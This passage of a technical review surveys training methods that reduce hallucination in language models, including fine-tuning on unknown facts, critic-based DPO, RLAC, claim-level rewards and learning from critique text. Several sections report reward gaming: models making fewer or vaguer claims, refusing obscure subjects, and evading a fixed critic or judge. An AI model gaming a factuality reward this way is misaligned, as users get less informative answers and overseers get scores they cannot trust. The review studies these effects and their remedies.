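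The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If training stopped early, before it had learned most of them, they did almost no harm. With longer training, accuracy on the test questions fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. When half the training facts were unknown, the formula predicts that learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

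The damage was worst when every training fact was unknown to the model. Accuracy on the facts the model had originally known best fell from 95.6% after brief training to 55.8% at the end. Learning unknown facts also reduced accuracy on types of questions that were not in the training set.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of this. The model correctly answered 61.8% of the questions it still attempted, both early and late in training. At the early stage, it attempted only 59% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model that always answered.

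The model reached 43.6% when trained on facts that it recalled only some of the time, compared with 40.5% when trained only on the most familiar facts. This supports correcting errors about facts the model sometimes recalls, instead of deleting everything it is unsure about.

These experiments used one model, short answers and supervised fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the findings may also apply to DPO, but they did not test this.

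In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) more recently found the same effect in other models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and offer an explanation. They trained the models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such decline when they left out the unknown facts.

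To find the cause, the researchers taught the model that made-up places were in real countries. Some names combined real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random strings or mixtures of the two types. The table shows the results after the model learned 10,000 new facts, with similarity measured inside the model before training.

| Name of the made-up place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
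|---|---|---|
| Random string | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Partly random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Combination of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model learned every new fact in all four cases, but forgot more old ones when the new names resembled real names. With a million facts, the loss reached 39 points for realistic names and stayed at 4 points or less for random strings. Running out of capacity or learning a general habit of guessing would not easily explain this difference. Kaplan and colleagues argue that similar names share part of their internal representation, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

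Corrections to biographies are the risky kind because real people's names resemble one another. FENCE's system can make up to nine revisions to each draft, or 18,000 in total, although many will be deletions or repeats. Kaplan and colleagues saw clear losses in that range, but their models were trained to imitate isolated facts, and a few corrected claims in a long biography may have a weaker effect.

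The damage also seems largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. During the main training, they penalised the model for moving away from the copy's predictions. The decline in performance on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. They call this self-distillation, a term that also covers training a model to answer as it does after reading a critique. The frozen copy in DPO has a similar purpose, so preference training may already limit the damage somewhat. If such a penalty also worked for long answers, a system like FENCE's could keep the correct date of birth.

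Even a model that has learned a fact this way may not be able to use it. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model trained on new specialist material did not reason about it reliably. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) does use preference pairs to update a model's knowledge, but in one experiment the model trained on 449 million tokens (word fragments) of text based on 265 articles before it trained on 52,582 preference pairs. The pairs therefore mainly had to elicit facts the model had already seen.

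### Four ways to choose the better answer

Xie and colleagues compared FENCE with three earlier methods that also use DPO but choose the pairs differently.

FactTune-FS, from Tian and colleagues, trains a model on pairs of its own answers, without critique or revision. The model writes several answers, an automatic checker scores each against retrieved text, and training favors the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This can only teach the model to write more like its own best answers. In the original tests, it still cut the error rate in biographies by 58% compared with Meta's standard Llama 2 chat model. Later studies, including RLAC, use it as a baseline.

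*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the retrieved text with the model's own judgement, using a method called Self-Eval-SKT. The model estimates the probability that each claim in an answer is true, and the average is the answer's score. The model was overconfident before training, so the team first taught it to judge answers to about 82,000 prompts, using reference answers to mark which were right. These reference answers bring in some outside information before the model judges its own work.

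The EVER method (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) has a model check and correct each sentence before writing the next, then pairs the corrected answer with uncorrected ones. Training on these pairs raised the precision of Llama 2 7B's biographies from 36.8% to 47.3% when the model checked its own sentences, and to 52.8% when it used retrieved evidence. But Kang and colleagues trained and tested on the same 183 people, so the model may have memorised corrections about them. This could also explain why training on text written with retrieved documents helped in their study (50.2% precision), whereas Gekhman and colleagues report that such training lowered factuality in *FLAME*.

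Xie and colleagues trained on 400 people and tested on 100 others. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its column gives the share of answers that were both true and informative.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Precision | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 17.2 | 50.96% | 58.9% |
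| Imitates the draft it rates highest | 20.1 | 18.1 | 52.52% | 59.2% |
| Own verdicts (Self-Eval-SKT) | 18.7 | 14.2 | 56.80% | 61.9% |
| Corrected answers (EVER) | 20.3 | 15.2 | 57.18% | 63.0% |
| Retrieval-based scores (FactTune-FS) | 18.8 | 13.3 | 58.45% | 64.6% |
| FENCE | 20.4 | 10.8 | 65.41% | 67.1% |

FENCE removed more than a third of the false claims, and the biographies gained two or three correct ones, so the higher precision did not come from writing less. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues trained did become more precise by writing less.

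Self-Eval-SKT did surprisingly well. A model's own verdicts gave over three quarters of the improvement that retrieval did here, even though models in Song, Zhang and colleagues' tests could barely pick out their own correct answers to trivia questions. The preliminary training on reference answers may be the reason. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues' own study, the full method raised precision on biographies by about 4 points and beat the version without that training by about the same amount, so the verdicts must have helped very little without it.

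EVER gained less than FactTune-FS, even though EVER corrects errors and FactTune-FS only ranks drafts. This may be because the corrections taught the model unfamiliar facts, or because EVER's critic in this comparison, an untrained Llama 3 8B, introduced its own mistakes.

### Critic, editing and removal

Xie and colleagues also combined the earlier methods with the FENCE critic to separate the effects of each part of their method. The next table starts with FactTune-FS, and each row after that makes one further change.

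| Version | Precision | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.96% | n/a |
| Ranks drafts with an untrained critic (FactTune-FS) | 58.45% | +7.49 |
| Ranks drafts with FENCE | 60.89% | +2.44 |
| Adds revised drafts, with every error corrected | 64.37% | +3.48 |
| Removes unfamiliar facts instead of correcting them | 65.41% | +1.04 |

Just over half of the total gain came from ranking ordinary drafts, before the better critic or any revision was added. Revision added about a quarter. The 2.44 points attributed to the critic may come partly from better search, since the team describes adding FENCE and the three search tools together.

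Removing unfamiliar facts made the smallest difference. The gain was consistent, at 0.96, 1.33 and 0.75 points when the top one, three and five answers counted as preferred, but the study reports no margins of error. False claims fell only from 11.1 to 10.8 per biography. Teaching unfamiliar facts may be less harmful in this kind of training than in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, or the familiarity check may miss too many unfamiliar facts.

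None of these versions isolates the effect of the written explanation. That would require a reviser that receives only FENCE's verdicts and the documents. The 3.48 points are evidence that training on corrected answers helps, and Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that the explanations might add little once the model has the corrections.

More correction does not always help either. Revising further passages kept improving the training answers, but the trained model stopped improving after the third.

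The test may overstate FENCE's improvement because training and testing used the same model to split the biographies into claims and the same search tools to find evidence. The generator may therefore have learned to favour claims that these tools can confirm. The TruthfulQA results, which come from a different judge, suggest that the improvement is at least partly real, but there FENCE leads FactTune-FS by only 2.6 points, compared with 7 on the biographies.

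The trained model also refused more often to write about obscure people, which can raise average precision by itself. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because precision rose for people at every level of fame. But within the most obscure group, the model may still have refused to write about the people it would have described least accurately.

Both generators in the study, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, are small and old. Before training, 61% and 49% of their claims in these biographies were false. Current models make far fewer errors, so a critic's false alarms could make a revision worse than the original. If the same critic then scored both versions, it could score the worse one higher, and training would make those errors more common.

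## Critiques checked and turned into rewards

Training on revised answers passes on any mistakes that the critic or reviser makes. A more cautious method uses the critique only to flag a suspicious claim. A validator with access to evidence then decides whether the claim is false, and its verdict becomes a reward for the generator, which never reads the critique.

### Searching for a false claim

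*RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, sets a generator against a critic that tries to catch it out. Suppose an answer makes *K* claims, and let *zₖ* be 1 if claim *k* is true and 0 if it is false. The answer is fully correct only if the product of all these values is 1. Since each value is either 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest of them:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} z_k = \min_{k} z_k$$

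To calculate the product, a program has to check every claim. To find the minimum, it only has to check one false claim, provided that something tells it where to look. RLAC trains the critic to do this. If the generator *G* writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and the critic *C* picks out claim *k*, the objective is

$$\max_{G}\;\min_{C}\;\mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim G(x),\; k \sim C(x,y)}\,[\,z_k\,]$$

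The critic tries to minimize this average by identifying false claims, and the generator tries to maximize it by writing answers without any. With a perfect critic, the average would be the share of answers that contain no false claims.

An imperfect critic may be more useful early in training. The untrained generator in the main experiment made about 12 false claims per biography, so a perfect critic would have given nearly every biography a reward of zero, however many false claims it contained. A critic that picked claims at random would give each biography an average reward equal to its factual precision, so more accurate biographies would receive higher rewards on average.

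The critic works from memory. Its prompt tells it to use its "existing knowledge" to find the clearest factual error, then give a reason, the sentence number, and the false claim in at most eight words. In the prompt's example, a biography states that Albert Einstein was born in New York City, and the critic's reason is that he was born in Ulm, Germany.

The validator first confirms that the claim appears in that sentence. Without this check, the critic could earn rewards by making up false claims and attributing them to the generator. The validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia, using part of FActScore. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed.

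False alarms do much less harm in this arrangement than in revision, because a wrong objection only uses one check and gives the generator a point. Missed errors are still a problem, because the generator and critic start as copies of the same model and may be wrong about the same facts. The critic can learn from the validator's verdicts which kinds of claim are often false, but the validator only checks claims that the critic objects to.

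### Eight-sentence biographies

The team trained the models on biographies of 120 people and tested them on biographies of 50 others. In each round, the generator wrote ten biographies of each person, and the critic objected to four claims in each biography. The team then trained both models on preference pairs. The generator's pairs ranked biographies that passed the check above ones that failed, and the critic's pairs ranked confirmed errors above rejected objections.

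The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. FactTune-FS, which ranks a model's own drafts, checks every claim.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Precision | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | n/a |
| General reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | n/a |
| Every claim checked (FactTune-FS) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

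RLAC's reduction in validator calls is more impressive than its gain in precision. Compared with FactTune-FS, it produced 0.8 fewer false claims per biography but also 0.8 fewer correct ones. The test covered only 50 subjects and had no margins of error, so the gain in precision could be noise, although RLAC also had higher precision with four-sentence biographies and with a smaller model. It used less than a fifth as many validator calls, and the reduction should grow with longer answers because the critic outputs the same number of claims regardless of length.

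FActScore was both the validator and the final test, so RLAC and FactTune-FS may have taught the generator to write claims that FActScore accepts. The general reward model had no such advantage, so the gap between it and the other two methods is probably somewhat exaggerated.

The critic was poor at first, and precision fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before rising. To test whether the critic needed to keep learning, the team also trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with a fixed critic, and with a validator that gave random verdicts.

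| Training of Qwen3-4B | Correct claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained alongside the generator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

Random verdicts made the model slightly worse, so the gains depend on the evidence and not just on extra training. The fixed critic gave the highest precision, partly because the model made fewer claims. Training the critic added almost four correct claims and one false claim per biography, a result most readers would probably prefer.

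The generator also learned to evade the fixed critic. Eventually, about 81% of the claims the fixed critic flagged were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic by round 16. Roughly 40% of the trained critic's objections therefore still found an error. Fewer than one in five of the finished models' claims were false, so the trained critic found errors considerably more often than picking claims at random would.

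### Rewards for a whole answer

A fast enough checker can grade the whole answer, so no critic is needed to choose which claims to test. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues developed a reward of this kind for reasoning models. They found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable non-reasoning models. They suspect the cause is training that rewards mathematics and code but largely ignores facts.

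For an answer with *F* supported claims out of *T*, their reward for precision, detail and general quality is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, b$$

Here *b* is 1 if the answer beats the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, and the constants λ and μ weight detail and quality. Adding 1 to *T* avoids division by zero and discourages very short answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5 on the first term, while one with ten claims, all true, scores 0.91. Because of the logarithm, going from 5 correct claims to 10 adds about as much as going from 10 to 19.

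*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved passages and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. RLAC's reward is also all-or-nothing, but here the verifier looks for errors itself and has the retrieved passages to check against.

With this reward, the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell by a relative 39.3%. The paper gives the starting rate as 76.2% in one place and 61.9% in another, so the relative figure is safer to use. On short questions, where the model could reply "I don't know", the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the model had to guess, it was about as accurate as before, so it had learned to decline questions without losing knowledge.

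The model's score on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, fell by only 1.4%, compared with 22.8% after training with a reward based on the claim checker VeriScore. That comparison may be unfair to claim-by-claim rewards, because the VeriScore version apparently lacked the bonus for general quality that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use.

A model can earn full marks under the all-or-nothing reward by answering "I don't know", which contradicts nothing. Chen, Asai and colleagues therefore penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and they stop training if its score on any test of general ability drops by more than 10%. They report that long answers kept nearly all their correct claims. Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward led to far fewer claims. It required support for every claim, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward requires only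 that nothing contradict the answer, so it does not penalise true but obscure details.

### A customer-support agent

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) used claim-level rewards in a real service. Their agent answers questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. It can search the programme's rules and look up customer records.

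Past replies from human operators were an obvious source of training data, but an automatic checker found full support for only 74.8% of their factual claims. Many of the others relied on records the agent couldn't see, so an agent that imitated these replies would learn to state facts it had no way of checking. The team used only the verified claims, as a list of points that a good answer should cover. The core of the reward is

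$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c)$$

where *p* is the share of the agent's claims that its own search results support, and *c* is its coverage of the verified points, adjusted for whether it addresses the customer's request. An answer with no supported claims earns nothing, however much it covers. The full reward also encourages the agent to look up relevant rules and penalises it for breaking them.

The table compares the trained agent with prompted models on 500 past conversations. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers. The last column is calculated from the published rates because some systems answered more often, while others more often asked a question or passed the customer to a person.

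| System | Flagged, share of text answers | Request addressed | Answered in text | Flagged, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 71.7% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with self-critique | 15.8% | 82.9% | 70.9% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, imitates GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, claim-level rewards | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% | 7.6% |

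Self-critique reduced GPT-5.5's error rate by only 1.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.3). Giving the model the entire knowledge base, about 47,000 tokens, reduced the rate from 17.5% to 17.1%. Most of its errors therefore did not come from missing documents.

Training with these rewards cut Qwen3.6-27B's errors from 68.6% to 8.6%. That is fewer than the 15.8% made by a stronger model that only had instructions to check its work. This is not a comparison between training and self-critique, because the trained agent still drafts each reply, critiques it and writes a final version.

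The 8.6% also includes answers that broke service rules as well as those with false claims. For example, some told an invited friend how much the person who invited them would earn. GPT-5.5 also supplied the judgements used in training, so the agent may have learned what this judge flags. Human assessors, who did not know which model had written each answer, provide better evidence. They found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the trained agent's answers and 5.0% of those from the agent that imitated GPT-5.5.

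The main drawback was relevance, since the trained agent addressed the customer's request less often than any other system in the table. Even so, in an eight-day trial with real customers, the share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% with the company's old scripted bot to 80.8% with the agent. Fewer customers came back within 48 hours (28.9%, down from 34.1%), so the agent was probably not just ending conversations without helping.

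### Sending the reward to the right words

Most of these methods give one reward to a whole answer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, often scaled by how much the rewards vary. If the advantage is positive, training makes every word in the answer more likely, including the words of any false claims.

Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, make the reward more specific by checking each sentence of a model's reasoning against the evidence. But one sentence can contain both true and false claims. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, therefore trace each claim back to the words that express it. A small model gives each claim a score *r* from −1 (the evidence is against it) to 1 (the evidence supports it). If the whole answer has advantage *A*, the words of that claim receive

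$$A_{\text{claim}} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is an estimate of how far to trust the verdict. The method calculates it by removing the most relevant sentence from the evidence and checking the claim again. *w* is high if the score changes a lot, since the verdict probably depended on that sentence, and low if the score barely changes, since the checker may have been relying on something else.

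The table works through some made-up cases with the study's settings.

| Answer's advantage | Claim's score | Change when evidence is removed | Weight | Claim's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.9 | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.71 |
| +1 | −0.9 | 0.02 | 0.33 | +0.37 |
| −1 | +0.9 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.71 |

Training discourages a false claim in a good answer in the first row and encourages a true claim in a bad answer in the last. The middle row shows a possible weakness. If the checker gives equally low scores to claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that the evidence doesn't cover, removing the contradicting sentence will hardly change the score, so the method would give little weight to a correct verdict that the claim is false.

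FARCA's gains were modest. On four tests of factual accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 17.9% before training, 23.2% after ordinary training on right and wrong answers, and 25.4% with FARCA. Rewarding whole sentences instead of individual claims gave an average of 24.4%. FARCA also raised the score on a mathematics test from 53.2% to 63.2%. This is unexpected because the mathematics problems received only ordinary training, so something besides the factual rewards may have differed between the runs.

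Checking every sentence is also slow. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the checker with a count of how often a sentence's subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. The team checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. Training with these counts took 1 hour 49 minutes on average, compared with about 10 hours for Li and Ng's method, and gave more accurate answers on most tests. However, the count ignores how the subject and object are related, so "Seattle is the capital of Washington" would score well because the two names often appear together. The method relies on a separate reward for the right final answer to correct such mistakes, so it would be less suitable for biographies, which have no single final answer.

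### Fewer, vaguer and more hedged claims

Besides making fewer claims or refusing to answer, a model can raise its factuality score by making each claim harder to get wrong.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, saw this when they trained a model to describe another model's internal state while that other model reads a text. A separate model tries to reconstruct the internal state from the description, and a more accurate reconstruction earns a higher reward. The descriptions often contain false claims about the text, so the researchers penalised these throughout training. The number of false claims fell, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged.

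In one example, the text announced an event promoting Korean language courses, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The description wrongly mentioned Loyola Chicago and UC Berkeley without the penalty, but with it named no university and placed the event in a "likely university setting". That is correct but leaves out most of what a reader would want to know.

A calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a model is 60% sure that an actor was born in 1962 and 95% sure that he was born in the 1960s. A true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 1.

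| Credit for a vague true claim | Expected reward for "1962" | Expected reward for "the 1960s" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.045 |

If the year and the vague claim earn equal credit, giving the year has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 95% sure of it. If the vague claim earns a tenth of a point, the threshold falls to about 52%.

Bazzani and Mossing's final version uses a similar rule, which gives high scores to specific, correct claims and almost nothing to vague truths. They applied this reward for only 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and their vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The study did not test the scoring rule and the shorter phase separately, so either could explain these results. The descriptions are an unusual kind of text, but a model writing biographies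 has the same incentive to be vague.

Other forms of gaming need different remedies.

| How a model can game the reward | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make fewer claims | Reward correct claims or coverage of verified points | Chen, Kulikov and colleagues; Stoianov and colleagues |
| Add true but irrelevant claims | Compare the answer with the original model's | Chen, Kulikov and colleagues |
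| Make claims vague | Give vague truths almost no credit | Bazzani and Mossing |
| Pad the answer | Penalise excessive length | *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* |
| Refuse or drift from normal behaviour | Penalise distance from the original model | Chen, Asai and colleagues |

The customer-support study tested some of these choices. Rewarding precision alone led to evasive answers, and the agent addressed only 61.8% of requests. Rewarding coverage alone raised this to 86.8%, but the judge flagged 76.7% of the answers. With both rewards, the agent addressed 68.3% of requests and the judge flagged 32.5% of the answers. Both problems persisted to some degree until the team added further checks, and relevance remained a weakness even then.

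*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines accuracy with quality by making one a condition of the other. An answer can earn points for good writing only if a trained critic finds no unsupported passages in it, so elegant writing cannot make up for a false claim. The share of answers with unsupported content on one set of questions fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, and scores for creative writing rose. But the same critic supplied the rewards and the final measurement. Adding the two rewards together did slightly better than imposing the condition on those questions and on creative writing, though worse on summaries, so the condition is not clearly an improvement.

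### What a number leaves out

In the Einstein example, the critic's output identifies the false claim, explains the problem and gives the right birthplace. RLAC's generator receives only a 0 for the whole biography, and it needs many such results to learn that New York was the problem. If none of its biographies mentions Ulm, it can't learn the right birthplace from the rewards. At most, it can learn to leave the birthplace out.

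Discarding the explanation also keeps the critic's unchecked claims out of the generator's training. The critic produced Ulm from memory, and the validator checks only the claim about New York. The critic would have earned the same reward for suggesting Munich, and a generator trained on its text might have learned that error. Leaving out unfamiliar facts may also avoid the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found when they trained models on such facts.

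A reward can keep more of the critique than RLAC's does. FARCA's reward keeps the location of the error, and the one built by Stoianov and colleagues keeps the type of error. Support specialists reviewed 674 of their agent's answers and wrote comments on mistakes such as confusing the inviter with the invited friend or failing to say when a bonus would arrive. The team turned the recurring complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks and kept the ten that caught common faults.

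These checks, along with a penalty for not addressing the customer's request, replaced a single score for following the rules. The share of flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of requests addressed rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. The comments evidently contained useful information that the single score left out, though the added penalty may explain some of the improvement.

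## Learning from the text of a critique

Training can also use the text of a critique. The model answers a question, reads a critique, answers again, and then learns to give the second answer on its first try. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this RL (reinforcement learning) from Text Feedback in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The critic is available only during training, so the method works only if the model's first answers improve.

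FENCE's generator also learned from revised answers, but its system prepared them all in advance. Here the model keeps writing new answers and revisions as it trains, and a reward determines how much it learns from each.

### Improving the first answer

Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for answer *y* to question *x*, and let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model writes that answer. The aim is to maximise the single-turn objective:

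$$J_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

This is the average reward of answers that the model writes with only the question in view. Ordinary multi-turn training instead maximises the total reward of both attempts, where *c* is the critique and *y′* is the second answer:

$$J_{\text{multi}} = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y) + R(x,y')], \qquad y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, c)$$

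The model can raise the second reward by getting better at following critiques, a skill that is useless when there is no critique. Only the first reward directly trains first answers, and it is the same right-or-wrong signal the model would get without a critic.

To connect the two attempts, Song and colleagues train the model to write the second answer from the question alone. Each second answer has an advantage *A*, which is its reward minus a baseline, and training changes the model in the direction

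$$A\,\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)$$

A revision with a positive advantage therefore becomes more likely as a first answer.

### When every revision succeeds

The usual baseline is the average reward of a group of *N* second answers to the same question. If they all succeed, each one's reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if they all fail. When each second answer succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the group teaches the model nothing is

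$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

| Success rate of second answers | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

So the better the critiques work, the less the model learns from them. Song and colleagues fix this by using the average reward of the *first* answers as the baseline. Suppose two of eight first answers are right and all eight second answers are right. The usual baseline gives each of the second answers an advantage of 0, while the new one gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The signal now disappears only when all the answers in both sets are right or all are wrong.

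The model writes *y′* after seeing the critique, but training raises the probability of *y′* without the critique. The exact correction for this mismatch multiplies each update by π(*y′* | *x*) / π(*y′* | *x*, *y*, *c*), which is very unstable for long answers. If each of 200 words were 5% less likely without the critique, the weight would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and a few unusual answers would dominate the training. Song and colleagues omit the correction and accept some bias, which worked better in their tests. The bias could matter a great deal for facts, though, because the correction would have given very little weight to answers that the model could not have written by itself.

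### Predicting the critique

Their second method trains the model to predict what the critic will write about its answer. It adds this to multi-turn training, with a constant λ that sets how much the prediction counts:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{multi}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(c \mid x, y)]$$

Learning from the text of a critique helps most when success is rare. Before training, the model solved about one in a thousand of the Binary Matrix puzzles, so it would have needed roughly a thousand attempts to get one reward. But every failed attempt comes with a critique that the model can learn from.

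A model that can predict critiques can also criticise its own answers later. Song and colleagues gave the trained model up to five rounds of self-critique on logic puzzles and maths problems. Its answers improved, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds. On the maths problems, the researchers also tried rewarding self-critiques based on the revisions they led to, but this added almost nothing unless they also trained the model to predict the critic's words.

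### Puzzles, mathematics and stories

The model being trained was Llama-3.1-8B, and the critic was the much larger Qwen3-235B. The table shows scores only for first answers, written without a critique. The writing scores run from 1 to 10, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The reward-only columns show results from training with GRPO, a standard method.

| Test | Untrained | Rewards only, one attempt | Rewards only, two attempts | Trained on second answers | Trained to predict critiques |
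|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (grids) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (routes) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24, trained on DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

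The gains on two of the puzzles are very large. In some cases, the critiques broke a habit that rewards alone had not, such as declaring every problem impossible. The gains in mathematics are much smaller. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a gain of three percentage points is about one problem.

Song and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on two attempts does little to improve the first answer. Most of their results support this, but on Binary Matrix the training raised accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%.

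To test whether the text of the critiques mattered, they replaced each critique with a single sentence telling the model whether its answer was correct. The model trained on second answers then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. This is good evidence that the critiques contained useful information beyond the verdict, but it does not show that the explanations helped, because a critique from a much larger model can also reveal part of the solution.

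Using first attempts as the baseline also led to larger improvements in first answers. Imitating only the correct second answers, as earlier work on code did, was less effective, probably because the model learned nothing from failed revisions.

### Scoring an answer word by word

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback without asking for a second answer. The model reads the feedback and then goes back over its original answer, estimating how likely each word now seems. This better-informed version of the model is called the teacher. For a word *yₜ* and feedback *f*, the signal is

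$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the answer up to that word. In one example, the model wrote a program to list the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The signal was strongly negative only around the part of the code that set the end of the range.

The same would apply to a birth date. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to 1962 and 30% to 1964, and these become 5% and 90% after a critique points out that the actor was born in 1964. The signals are then log(0.05/0.60) = −2.5 for 1962 and log(0.90/0.30) = +1.1 for 1964. The method, called SDPO, uses the 100 most likely words (or word fragments) at each position, so it can train the model toward 1964 even if the answer contained only 1962, which RLAC's reward of 0 for the whole biography cannot do.

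On 131 programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and, where available, one of the model's own correct solutions. Training used half of each problem's tests and the final check used all of them, so this result does not measure how well the model would do on new problems.

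Hübotter and colleagues also varied the feedback. After up to 60 steps of training, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with a correct solution alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the model's failed attempt to the feedback lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stay close to that attempt.

SDPO also did better than GRPO on science questions and tool use, averaging 70.2% against 66.6%. In these tests the model received no outside text, only correct answers it had found itself, so part of SDPO's advantage must come from judging each word separately. However, the method depends on the model understanding the feedback, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model in one comparison.

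*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gets the same kind of signal from users' next messages, such as a complaint that they had asked for a yes-or-no answer.

### Does text beat a score?

The most direct comparison comes from a small study, *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026). It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 282 maths problems and tested it on 30 others, with 12 answers to each. The model got 19.7% right after training on right-or-wrong rewards, 30.6% when its teacher was given a reference solution, and 35.8% when the teacher was given a step-by-step critique of the model's attempt.

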